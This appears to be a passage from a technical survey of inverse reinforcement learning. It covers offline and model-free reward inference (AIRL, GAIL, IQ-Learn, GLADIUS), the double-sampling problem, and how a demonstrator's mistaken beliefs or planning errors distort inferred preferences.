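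This pessimism keeps a planner from choosing an action just because sampling error made it look good. Zhao and colleagues prove that a policy planned with the estimated reward in the true environment is close to optimal if the recordings cover at least one near-optimal policy well, even if they don't cover every alternative.

"Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?" shows that the number of recorded episodes needed grows no faster than H⁴S²C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The coefficient C measures coverage by comparing how often a policy of interest visits each state and action with how often the recordings do. It is 1 if the recordings come from the demonstrator and the policy of interest is the demonstrator's own. It is infinite if the policy of interest takes an action the recordings never contain. When the observer can explore, the number of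 actions A replaces C. The paper concludes that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning in this sense.

That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a policy that works, but it doesn't help much in finding out what the demonstrator likes. When the demonstrator always takes a1, the recordings contain no data on a2, so a2 receives the largest penalty, as if the demonstrator disliked it. A planner will then tend to choose a1 whatever q is, but the observer still does not know whether the demonstrator prefers A or B. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) also objects that subtracting a penalty from each reward separately cannot recover the intended set of rewards exactly.

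An alternative is to report what the recordings leave undetermined. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), recent work on offline data replaces the feasible set with the tightest subset and superset of it that an observer can learn. The subset contains rewards that explain the behaviour whatever the unrecorded actions do, and the superset contains those that explain it for at least one possible effect of those actions.

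In the example with p = 0.7, an unknown q and a reward that depends only on the state, the behaviour is explained for every value of q only if A and B have equal rewards. Every reward explains it for some value of q. The recordings therefore give no information about which state the demonstrator prefers. If the observer learned from another source that q is at most 0.6, the two sets would coincide and contain only rewards that are at least as high for B as for A.

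### World models for robots

Counting is useless when the state is a camera image, because the same image almost never occurs twice. The usual replacement is a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict what an action will lead to. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained one while a robot was learning a task from demonstrations. The demonstrations contained observations but no actions, so the robot had to learn what its actions do from its own attempts.

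Their system, MPAIL2, trains several networks together:

1. An encoder compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers.
2. The world model predicts the next list from the current one and the robot's action. It learns from the robot's own experience and does not depend on the reward.
3. A reward network scores each pair of successive lists. It learns to give higher scores to the demonstrations than to the robot's own attempts.
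4. A value network estimates the reward that will follow after the planned actions.
5. A planner tries out many sequences of actions in the world model and favours those with the highest predicted reward and value. A policy network suggests some of the sequences.

The robot's failures provide the data on bad actions that good demonstrations lack. This works only if the robot can be allowed to fail.

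Han and colleagues used two robot arms and trained every network from scratch. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The first number in a pair is for the best saved version and the second is for the last saved version.

| Method | Push a block | Pick up and place an object | Put a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100 / 62 | 82 / 68 | 55 / 35 |
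| Without the planner | 64 / 34 | 16 / 16 | 4 / 2 |
| Without the planner or world model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 94 | 12 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training for the pick-and-place task took less than 40 minutes. The last two methods had more information than MPAIL2, because both received the demonstrator's actions and the reinforcement learner also received a hand-designed reward where one was available. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the world model. Without it, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. Adding the planner then raised the success rate on pick-and-place from 16% to 82%.

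The researchers chose the best versions afterwards by testing how well each one worked. Someone without such a test would have to use the last version, which pushed the block much less reliably than cloning did. Han and colleagues attribute this kind of instability to the reward, which keeps changing as the robot's attempts improve.

Han and colleagues also tested transfer by having the robot move the object in a new direction, starting from its already trained networks. For pick-and-place, the best version succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 53% when training started from scratch. For the last version, the figures were 47% and 43%, with large differences between runs. In the pushing task, the last version did worse after transfer (64%) than from scratch (80%). The robot's dynamics stayed the same in these tests, so we cannot tell from them whether the inferred reward would still work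 with a different arm.

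## Methods that use sampled transitions instead of a model

MPAIL2's world model predicts the next state, but many IRL calculations need only averages over next states, such as the expected value of V(s') or the expected hours of warmth. *Model-free* methods estimate these averages from samples, without knowing the transition probabilities. The samples come from running a policy in the environment or from existing recordings.

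| Method | Data besides the demonstrations | What replaces the transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL | Trajectories from another policy | Those trajectories, reweighted |
| Guided cost learning | New trajectories in every round | Trajectories from a policy trained alongside the reward |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning, adversarial IRL | New trajectories in every round | The learner's own experience |
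| IQ-Learn, temporal-difference estimation, GLADIUS | None | The next states in the demonstrations |
| Loop-free IRL | Recorded trajectories from a reference policy | The next states in both sets of recordings |

### Reweighting trajectories from another policy

Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced *relative entropy IRL* in 2011. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method looks for the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's feature totals while staying as close as possible to the distribution under a baseline policy b. In the solution, the probability of a trajectory τ with feature totals φ(τ) is proportional to its probability under b times exp(θ·φ(τ)).

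To find the weights θ, the observer has to predict the feature totals for each guess, as in maximum entropy IRL. Instead of computing them with a forward pass, the observer takes trajectories from any policy μ and gives each one the weight

w(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) × Π b(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t)

The prediction is the weighted average of the feature totals. A trajectory's probability under either policy is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities.

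Suppose the heated room starts cold and the baseline policy, which also supplies the samples, presses the button half the time. In a typical set of eight one-hour runs, three presses warm the room, one press fails, and the other four runs are spent waiting in the cold. To predict the behaviour of someone with a weight of 1 on warmth, the observer counts each warm run e (about 2.72) times and each cold run once. Warm runs then make up 3e/(3e + 5), or 62%, of the total. The observer doesn't need to know beforehand that pressing works three times in four, because the sample already reflects that rate.

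But that prediction is too high. The soft-optimal policy presses 68% of the time and warms the room in only 51% of runs. With a weight of 3, the reweighted share is 92%, even though someone who always pressed would succeed only 75% of the time. Relative entropy IRL uses the same trajectory formula as the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL, so it has the same bias towards lucky outcomes.

Reweighting also works badly if the sampling policy seldom behaves like the demonstrator. For example, a demonstrator who chooses correctly between two actions 90% of the time gets 20 choices in a row right in 12% of runs, while a policy that chooses at random does so in about one run in a million. The estimate then depends on a few trajectories with very large weights.

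### Training the sampling policy

In 2016 Finn, Levine and Abbeel proposed *guided cost learning*, which improves the sampling policy as the reward improves:

1. Run the current policy in the environment to collect trajectories.
2. Reweight the trajectories and adjust the reward to bring the predictions closer to the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy under the new reward by reinforcement learning, and return to step 1.

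The policy gradually concentrates on trajectories that matter for the prediction. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the objective for step 3. They want the policy's distribution over trajectories to be as close as possible to the one implied by the reward. The transition probabilities cancel once more, and the policy has to maximise the expected sum of

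r(s,a) − log π(a|s)

This is the entropy-regularised objective from maximum causal entropy IRL. Reinforcement learning can maximise it by trial and error, without using a transition model to solve the soft Bellman equations. Early in training, when the policy still behaves very differently from the demonstrator, supplementing the samples with a rough estimate of the demonstrator's policy can make the weights less erratic.

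### Imitation with a discriminator

Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), also from 2016, does not use these weights. It adapts a method from image generation in which one neural network produces fake pictures and another, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner then practises in the environment and receives a reward for state-action pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

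Let ρ_E(s,a) be the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator visits a state and takes an action there, and ρ(s,a) the same frequency for the learner. These frequencies are called *occupancy measures*. With equal numbers of examples from both, the best possible discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ(s,a))

In the earlier environment with states A and B, the demonstrator takes a1 71% of the time and therefore spends about 71% of the time in B. If the learner begins by acting at random and we ignore the effect of the starting state, the discriminator outputs 0.67 for taking a1 in B, 0.25 for taking a2 in A, and 0.45 for the other two pairs. This pushes the learner towards taking a1 and spending time in B.

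As the learner improves, its frequencies converge with the expert's, and the discriminator's output approaches 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes the output useless as a reward. If the actions then swapped effects, a new learner trained on that output would find every policy equally good. GAIL leaves only a policy to reuse, and a policy can fail when the dynamics change.

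GAIL differs from behavioural cloning because it matches occupancy measures, so the learner must reach the states the demonstrator visited as well as copy the actions taken there. It learns how to reach those states by acting in the environment.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it would contain a reward. In the simplest version of their method, *adversarial IRL* (AIRL), the discriminator is

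D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [ exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) ]

where π is the learner's current policy, whose action probabilities are known, and f is a function to be learned. Training D is an ordinary classification problem, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as binary logistic regression. The learner's reward is

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

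so the learner maximises f plus the usual bonus for randomness.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere. Then exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the log of the demonstrator's policy and is not constant. This log-policy reward is still higher for a1 after the actions swap effects.

The full version of AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is the reward to be recovered, and h supplies a potential shaping term that can account for the value of future states. The formula allows g to depend on both the state and the action, but the proof of recovery requires g to depend only on the state.

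The proof applies to a soft-optimal demonstrator in a deterministic environment, with a true reward r(s) that also depends only on the state. The log of the demonstrator's policy is then r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). At the optimum, f must equal it, and rearranging gives

[ g(s) − h(s) ] − [ r(s) − V(s) ] = γ [ V(s') − h(s') ]

The left-hand side depends only on the current state, so the right-hand side must be the same for every state that can follow it. If chains of such links connect all the states, V − h is constant everywhere. Then h equals the true value function up to a constant, and g equals the true reward up to a constant.

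In the example with A and B, the demonstrator's log-probability is 0.9 higher for a1 than for a2. With γ = 0.9, h and g must both be 1 higher in B than in A. AIRL therefore gives the correct result that B is worth 1 more than A. But like any method that assumes a state-only reward, it would give the same result, wrongly, for someone who enjoyed a1 itself.

Random outcomes cause a different problem. Pressing the button in a cold room can leave it cold or make it warm, so f takes two different values unless h is the same for a cold room and a warm one, while the log-probability of pressing has only one value. If the occupant prefers warmth, no choice of g and h satisfies the equation exactly. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the right quantity, but the proof of recovery no longer applies.

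Fu and colleagues also state a broader theorem, not limited to deterministic environments, that any state-only reward explaining the behaviour in a linked environment will work under all dynamics. This is too strong, because when outcomes are random, the actions must also differ enough in their effects.

### The ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. With a reward function that depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under a new transition matrix. When the reward could also depend on the action, the policy for the new transition matrix was only slightly better than random.

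They then tested transfer in two simulated control tasks. In the first, a maze, they moved a wall to block the old route to the goal. In the second, a four-legged robot called an "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs so that it needed a different gait. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the following average scores over five runs, where higher is better. "Trajectory discriminator" refers to a version of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories.

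| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. None of the other imitation methods got it to move forwards. The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because AIRL trained a new policy on the disabled body, while GAIL's policy was never trained on it. The two AIRL rows are a fairer comparison, because both policies were trained in the new environment and the difference comes from the form of the reward.

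The ant trained on the inferred reward scored only 41% as much as it did when trained on the true one. Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On the standard running task for another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions but 892 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,811 for the demonstrator. The standard task penalises effort, which may be why a reward that ignored the actions did so badly.

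### Estimating from the demonstrations alone

Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL all require the learner to try out actions in the environment. An economist who has only a bus company's records cannot do this, and a hospital would not let a partly trained program treat patients. Offline estimators instead use only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

*IQ-Learn*, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns a single function Q instead of separate networks for a reward and a policy. Q determines the soft value V and the policy, and it also implies a reward for each recorded transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s'). IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximises

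E[ ψ(Q(s,a) − γV(s')) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first average is over the demonstrations, the second is over starting states, and ψ discourages large rewards. Optimizing this objective makes the implied rewards high where the demonstrator went, while keeping the value of the starting states low.

Without ψ, the objective is behavioural cloning. Over the demonstrator's discounted visits, the average of V(s) − γV(s') equals (1 − γ) times the average starting value. Substituting this into the objective cancels the two V(s') terms and leaves the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the average log-probability of the recorded actions. The transitions therefore affect the answer only through ψ, which is used to choose among rewards.

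Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, object that the resulting Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation, so a reward calculated from it may be wrong. Recovering the reward reliably requires an estimator that makes the Bellman equation hold in the data, which is difficult.

### Why squared errors are misleading

Suppose the reward for pressing in a cold room is known to be 0, and a program wants to check whether Q = 3.75 is right. In the original example, a warm room was worth 5 and a cold one 3.75, with γ = 0.8. The program has no transition model, so for each recorded press it computes the sampled error

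δ = r(s,a) + γV(s') − Q(s,a)

The error is 0.25 if the room became warm and −0.75 if it stayed cold. Since pressing warms the room three times in four, the errors average zero.

A program that trains by minimising squared errors gets a different result. The squares are 0.0625 and 0.5625, and their average is 0.1875 even though Q is exactly right. In general,

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + γ² × variance of V(s')

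where the averages and the variance are over the possible next states. The first term is the squared Bellman error, which the program should minimise. The second measures how much the value of the next state varies by chance. More data doesn't remove it.

The program can reduce the variance term by making V more nearly equal across states, which understates the demonstrator's preferences. For example, a warm room is worth 3.66 more than a cold one to the soft-optimal occupant who makes the choice that favours warmth nine times in ten. Even if the observer has unlimited recordings, knows the action probabilities exactly, and uses pressing as the anchor action with its correct rewards, minimising the squared sampled errors gives a difference in value of only 2.94.

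Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their errors has the right average. Researchers therefore call it the *double sampling* problem. But a recording contains only one next state for each action taken.

### Temporal-difference estimation

The economists Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid the variance term by holding the prediction target fixed. Their approach builds on Hotz and Miller's shortcut, which requires the discounted total of each feature after each action. For a feature φ, this total satisfies

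H(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[H(s',a')]

where a' is the demonstrator's next action. Hotz and Miller need a transition model for the expectation, but the recordings already contain examples of s' and a'.

In one version, the program starts with a guess at H and computes φ(s,a) + γH(s',a') for every recorded step. It then fits a new function that predicts these numbers from s and a, and repeats with the new function. Because the numbers stay fixed during each fit, the best prediction is their average, and the program can't reduce the error by flattening H. This is *temporal-difference learning*, a standard reinforcement learning technique that updates a prediction using the prediction one step later. Once the program has the totals, it estimates the reward weights from the recorded choices.

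However, the repeated fits may not converge. Kang and colleagues report that such methods can diverge even with infinite data and a function class that contains the right answer. Adusumilli and Eckardt's other version updates H in small steps and has better guarantees, but only when H is a weighted sum of chosen functions. Rawat and Rust still see promise in combining temporal-difference learning with two-step methods from economics.

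### GLADIUS and the second network

Kang and colleagues keep the squared errors and subtract the variance. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a second network M(s,a) to predict V(s') from the state and action. With squared-error training, the best prediction is the expected value of the next state, and the average squared error that remains is the variance of V(s'). The corrected error for a recorded transition is

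[ r(s,a) + γV(s') − Q(s,a) ]² − γ² [ V(s') − M(s,a) ]²

For pressing in the cold room, the best M is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3.75 = 4.69. Its average squared error is 0.293, and multiplying by γ² gives 0.1875, which is exactly the excess the correction needs to remove.

The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Hold Q fixed and adjust M to predict V(s') better.
2. Hold M fixed and adjust Q to make the recorded actions more probable and the corrected errors smaller. The errors count only for the anchor action, because that is the only action with a known reward.

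After training, the reward for any action is Q(s,a) − γM(s,a), where M is a second network that estimates the expected value of the next state, so no transition model is needed to compute it. When the state has many parts, M is much easier to learn than the full distribution of next states. In deterministic environments, V(s') is always the same for a given state and action, so the second network is unnecessary.

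Kang and colleagues prove that training converges to the best solution even though the problem isn't convex. Gradient descent doesn't get stuck because the slope of the objective can't become small while its value is still far from the minimum. The error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded transitions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the conditions explicitly: the network must be able to represent the true Q, and it must be possible to adjust its outputs at the sampled states and actions independently.

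The main test was a simulated version of Harold Zurcher's problem. Maintenance cost 1 for each unit of mileage, replacing the engine cost 5, and every trajectory covered 100 periods. The table gives the average percentage error in the inferred rewards, weighted by how often each state and action occurred.

| Trajectories | Rust's method, exact transition model | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
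|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 119 | 46 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS did better than Rust's method, which had the exact transition model and the correct formula for the reward. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the concentration of the data at low mileages. Another possible reason is that replacement may have been the anchor, in which case GLADIUS would have been given a reward that Rust's method had to estimate. This would explain why, with 50 trajectories, GLADIUS's estimate of the replacement cost was within 0.002 of the truth at every mileage, even where there were only one or two replacements to learn from. For maintenance alone, its average error with 50 trajectories was about 6%, compared with 3.5% for Rust's method. With 1,000 trajectories, however, GLADIUS was also more accurate for maintenance.

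The very large errors for IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning are hard to interpret. Neither method normally uses an anchor, so the errors may come from a shaping term rather than a failure to fit the data.

GLADIUS did poorly where there was little data. With 50 trajectories, nobody in the test data continued maintenance at a mileage of 10, and GLADIUS estimated the cost there as 13.7, when the true cost was 10. Rust's method came closer, with an estimate of 9.7, because it assumed that the cost was proportional to mileage.

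The advantage of avoiding a transition model is clearest when the state has many variables. Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state without labelling them as irrelevant. With 1,000 trajectories, the error rose from 1.2% with two extra variables to 11.4% with 100. A table of transition probabilities would have been impossibly large. The convergence proof doesn't cover this result, because it requires at least as many adjustable weights as there are distinct state-action pairs in the calculation. A network of the size they used has little more than a thousand weights for tens of thousands of distinct states.

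### Inverse reinforcement learning without the loop

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) removes the repeated alternation between reward and policy that slows down guided cost learning and AIRL. The method starts with a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise. To do this, the network learns which direction to move a slightly wrong action to make it more like the demonstrator's. That direction is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action.

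For a soft-optimal demonstrator, log π(a|s) is Q(s,a) − V(s) at a temperature of 1, and V doesn't depend on the action. The slope of log π is therefore also the slope of Q. The method then has three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Train a Q network whose slope matches the diffusion policy's, and estimate V from it. A slope says nothing about the overall level, so Q is still missing an unknown number b(s) for each state.
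2. Choose b(s) to make the implied rewards, Q(s,a) − γV(s') after adding b to both, as small as possible. In states where the task has ended, Q must be zero.
3. Train a reward network to predict the implied rewards.

Stage 2 has to determine one unknown number per state, the same ambiguity an anchor action would resolve. Preferring small rewards is convenient but no more reliable than Ng and Russell's penalty. In the environment with A and B, where the true reward is 1 for being in B, choosing the smallest rewards that explain the demonstrator's choices would give B a bonus of only 0.45 and a1 a bonus of 0.50. Stage 2 also squares a quantity that depends on a sampled next state, so it has the same variance problem when outcomes are random.

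Chen and colleagues tested the method on mazes and simulated robot tasks. Training, including that of the diffusion policy, took 0.43 to 1.87 hours, which was 41% to 69% less time than the fastest alternative for each task. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

These are good results, but they don't test transfer to new dynamics. Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the inferred rewards only in the original environments, where even a heavily shaped reward can work well. The method also became less accurate with fewer demonstrations, because it learns the slope of Q only near actions the demonstrator took.

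### How model-free these methods are

A "model-free" method doesn't build or receive an explicit transition model, but it still needs information about the transitions. For example, Rawat and Rust note that the convergence proof for Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. That unlimited data would also be enough to calculate the transition probabilities.

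In control engineering, *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (Cao, Li and Wang, 2026) presents two algorithms for inferring the shared costs of a large population of cooperating agents, one model-based and one model-free. The model-free algorithm replaces the unknown system matrices with quantities estimated from recorded trajectories by least squares. The two algorithms are equivalent only if the trajectories satisfy certain rank conditions, meaning that they vary enough to determine those quantities.

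Methods that interact with the environment can collect the varied transitions they need, if failures along the way are acceptable. In practice they usually learn in a simulator, which is itself a hand-built transition model. Fu and colleagues' test with 16 states depended on a model more directly, because it found the policies with soft value iteration, a planning method that requires the transition probabilities.

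Offline methods are limited to the variety of actions in the demonstrations. GLADIUS assumes that the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability in every state they visit. If the demonstrator always takes a1, the second network has no data from which to estimate what a2 would lead to.

A transition model can also become necessary again when the inferred reward has to work in a changed environment. Kang and colleagues distinguish changes in incentives from changes in what actions do. If a company changes people's incentives, an analyst can add the change to the inferred reward and find the new best policy from the old recordings. But if actions have different effects, the old recordings no longer describe the environment, and the analyst has to model the new transitions unless a learner can practise in the new environment, as the disabled ant did.

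Finally, offline estimators assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics match the true dynamics. They do so whenever they use the recorded next states to calculate what the demonstrator expected to gain. Suppose the button in the heated room is disconnected, but the occupant still expects it to bring warmth and presses it in nine cold hours out of ten. The recordings show the same next state after pressing as after waiting. GLADIUS would therefore attribute the whole difference in behaviour to the immediate reward, and wrongly conclude that pressing the button in a cold room gives the occupant 2.2 more immediate reward than waiting.

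## When the demonstrator's beliefs differ from the true dynamics

The occupant who keeps pressing a disconnected button is acting sensibly, given what they believe about it. Their choice depends on the transition model in their head, their *subjective dynamics*, written P̃ here. They compare pressing with waiting by what they expect each action to do:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P̃(s'|s,a) V(s')

The true model P does not affect this comparison and only determines what happens next. An observer who knew both models would use P̃ to predict the demonstrator's choices and P to predict the states that follow. Most of the methods described so far use one model for both, so even an observer with a perfect model of the environment can infer the wrong reward.

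### Mistaking overconfidence for indifference

Suppose a walker can jump over a ditch to reach a goal worth 1, or stay on the near side and get nothing. The jump succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the walker lands in the ditch, which is worth D. Jumping is at least as good as staying if

p + (1 − p)D ≥ 0, which means D ≥ −p/(1 − p)

A walker who believes that p is 0.9 will jump if D is at least −9. Suppose jumps succeed only half the time. An observer who sees the walker jump and assumes that the walker knows the true odds will conclude that D is at least −1. If the walker actually values the ditch at, say, −5, that conclusion is wrong, because the observer has mistaken the walker's overconfidence for not much minding the ditch.

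More recordings only make the observer more certain of the mistake. Suppose the walker is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1 and estimates that jumping is worth 0.4 more than staying, so they jump 60% of the time. An observer who assumes p = 0.5 would infer from that frequency that D is −0.2. A robot that adopted this value would attempt a jump with a 60% chance of success, even though such a jump loses 1.4 on average by the walker's own preferences.

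Pessimism has the opposite effect. Someone who values the ditch at −0.5 but thinks that only one jump in ten succeeds will stay put, although jumping is worth 0.25 on average. The observer will conclude that the ditch is at least twice as bad for them as it actually is.

### More unknowns than the behaviour can determine

An observer cannot infer both the demonstrator's beliefs and the reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions, because there are too many unknowns. With n states and k actions, the policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, while the reward has nk unknowns and the subjective dynamics add another nk(n − 1). With ten states and five actions, the observer has 40 numbers from which to determine 500 unknowns, or 501 if the discount factor is also unknown. Rawat and Rust make the same argument with a slightly different count.

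If the reward is unrestricted, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that explains the policy under any subjective dynamics. Even if the reward is assumed to depend only on the state, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour. If the occupant of the heated room makes the choice that favours warmth nine times in ten, and knows that the button works three times in four, their preference for warmth is 2.93. If they think the button always works, it is 2.75. If they think it works one time in ten, it is 7.69, because only a strong preference would make them choose so consistently when the button rarely works.

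Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs match the true dynamics. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It is reasonable for someone as experienced as Harold Zurcher, but much less so for someone in their first week with an unfamiliar machine. It cannot be tested using the recorded transitions, because they show what happened and not what the demonstrator expected.

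### Learning beliefs when the goal is known

If the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants, they can infer the demonstrator's beliefs from the behaviour instead. For example, the observer could offer the walker bets on their own jumps. A walker who will risk losing $9 to win $1 believes that at least nine in ten of their jumps succeed, provided that $9 matters nine times as much to them as $1. The observer can then use this belief to work out how much the walker minds the ditch.

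Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, applied this idea to a monkey controlling a brain-machine interface, a device that translates recorded brain activity into movement. They knew the goal of each task and looked for the internal model that best explained the monkey's neural commands. This model differed from the interface's true dynamics and explained the commands significantly better than the true dynamics did.

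In a follow-up study, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to targets on a screen. The researchers had set the rule that turned brain activity into cursor movement, so they knew the true dynamics exactly. What a monkey saw took 100 to 133 milliseconds to affect its commands, and the commands suggested that it was compensating by predicting the cursor's current position. To fit an internal model, the researchers assumed that the monkey aimed straight at the target from this predicted position.

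Both monkeys reached nearly every target with the cursor, but they did not always aim accurately. The mismatch between the internal model and the true rule explained about 65% of the cursor errors. When the researchers changed the rule, the internal models gradually came to match the new one. These results required recordings from tens of neurons at once. Internal models fitted only to simpler measures of behaviour could not explain the errors, which is discouraging for an observer who can only watch the demonstrator.

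Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, nevertheless estimate beliefs from actions alone. They record a person attempting several tasks with known rewards, and assume that the person is soft-optimal under subjective dynamics that stay the same throughout. They then fit a Q function for each task and one transition model for all the tasks by minimising

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

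The first sum is small when the recorded actions are probable. In the second, δ is the amount by which Q violates the soft Bellman equation under the candidate beliefs, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. The fit does not use the recorded next states, because they reflect the real dynamics.

With only one task, the observer could explain each action by supposing the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. That explanation fails when the same action in the same place also has to make sense for other goals. Reddy and colleagues can narrow the possibilities further by assuming the person has only confused the actions with one another, and so expects "left" to do what some mixture of the real actions does.

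The method was tested on a 7-by-7 grid with simulated users who had mixed up the four direction buttons. A full table of a user's beliefs about this grid has 9,408 free numbers, or 588 if the user has only confused the actions. One task supplies at most 147 numbers to estimate them from. The estimates were more accurate with more tasks, and when the user's confusion was the same in every square rather than varying between squares.

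Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer an unknown reward from a user who was confused in the same way everywhere. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it used the true dynamics, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the user's beliefs as estimated from the earlier tasks. A version of Herman and colleagues' joint estimation did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

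Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and they often crashed. The transition model that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real one, as if they expected the craft to fall more gently. A program then used this model to assist the players. For each key press, it predicted where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to there under the real physics. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

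However, the players might not have believed that the game ran at the slower speed. Someone who knows the physics but reacts too slowly could play the same way. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. The game study also used a known reward throughout, so it did not test whether the method can find out what real people want.

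### Wrong beliefs or unusual tastes

Professional tennis players make many real choices, and their goal seems obvious. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The server aims each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. The dynamics are the probability that a serve in each direction lands in and the probability that the server then wins the rally. These probabilities can depend on the score and on where the server aimed the last two first serves.

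If both players were choosing optimally, all three directions would give the server the same chance of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues rejected this hypothesis for most of the elite players they studied. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, if Djokovic did not adapt. The gain is so large partly because, under tennis scoring, raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

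The researchers then looked for beliefs that would explain the actual serves. These beliefs depend on how far ahead servers are assumed to plan. If servers plan for the whole game, their beliefs have to be much more pessimistic than the facts warrant. A model in which they think only about the current point usually fitted best, and the observed choices were close to optimal given the beliefs it estimated. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers choose badly mainly because they misjudge their own and the receiver's strengths, rather than because they cannot optimise.

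Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, makes the opposite assumption about data from the same source, the Match Charting Project. Dupuy assumes that players maximise perfectly but may care how they win a point as well as whether they win it. Players choose how much risk to take with a serve. A safer serve is more likely to land in but easier to return, so it leads to more rallies. Many players serve more cautiously than they would if they only wanted to win. Dupuy infers that 119 of 151 players get extra satisfaction from winning rallies, although the estimate is statistically significant for only 76 of them. Without this preference, a player's expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would have been about $33,000 higher.

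The two studies concern different choices, so both could be right. But a player who overestimated the risk of missing with a harder serve would also be cautious, and one who enjoyed serving at the body might appear to have wrong beliefs about where serves succeed. The researchers need evidence other than the choices themselves to distinguish beliefs from tastes. Dupuy offers some, including players' comments about enjoyment and the large share of training time they spend on rallies.

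### Errors in planning

People can also choose badly when their beliefs are accurate. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences together with false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, a common planning error. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. They prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to them today. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

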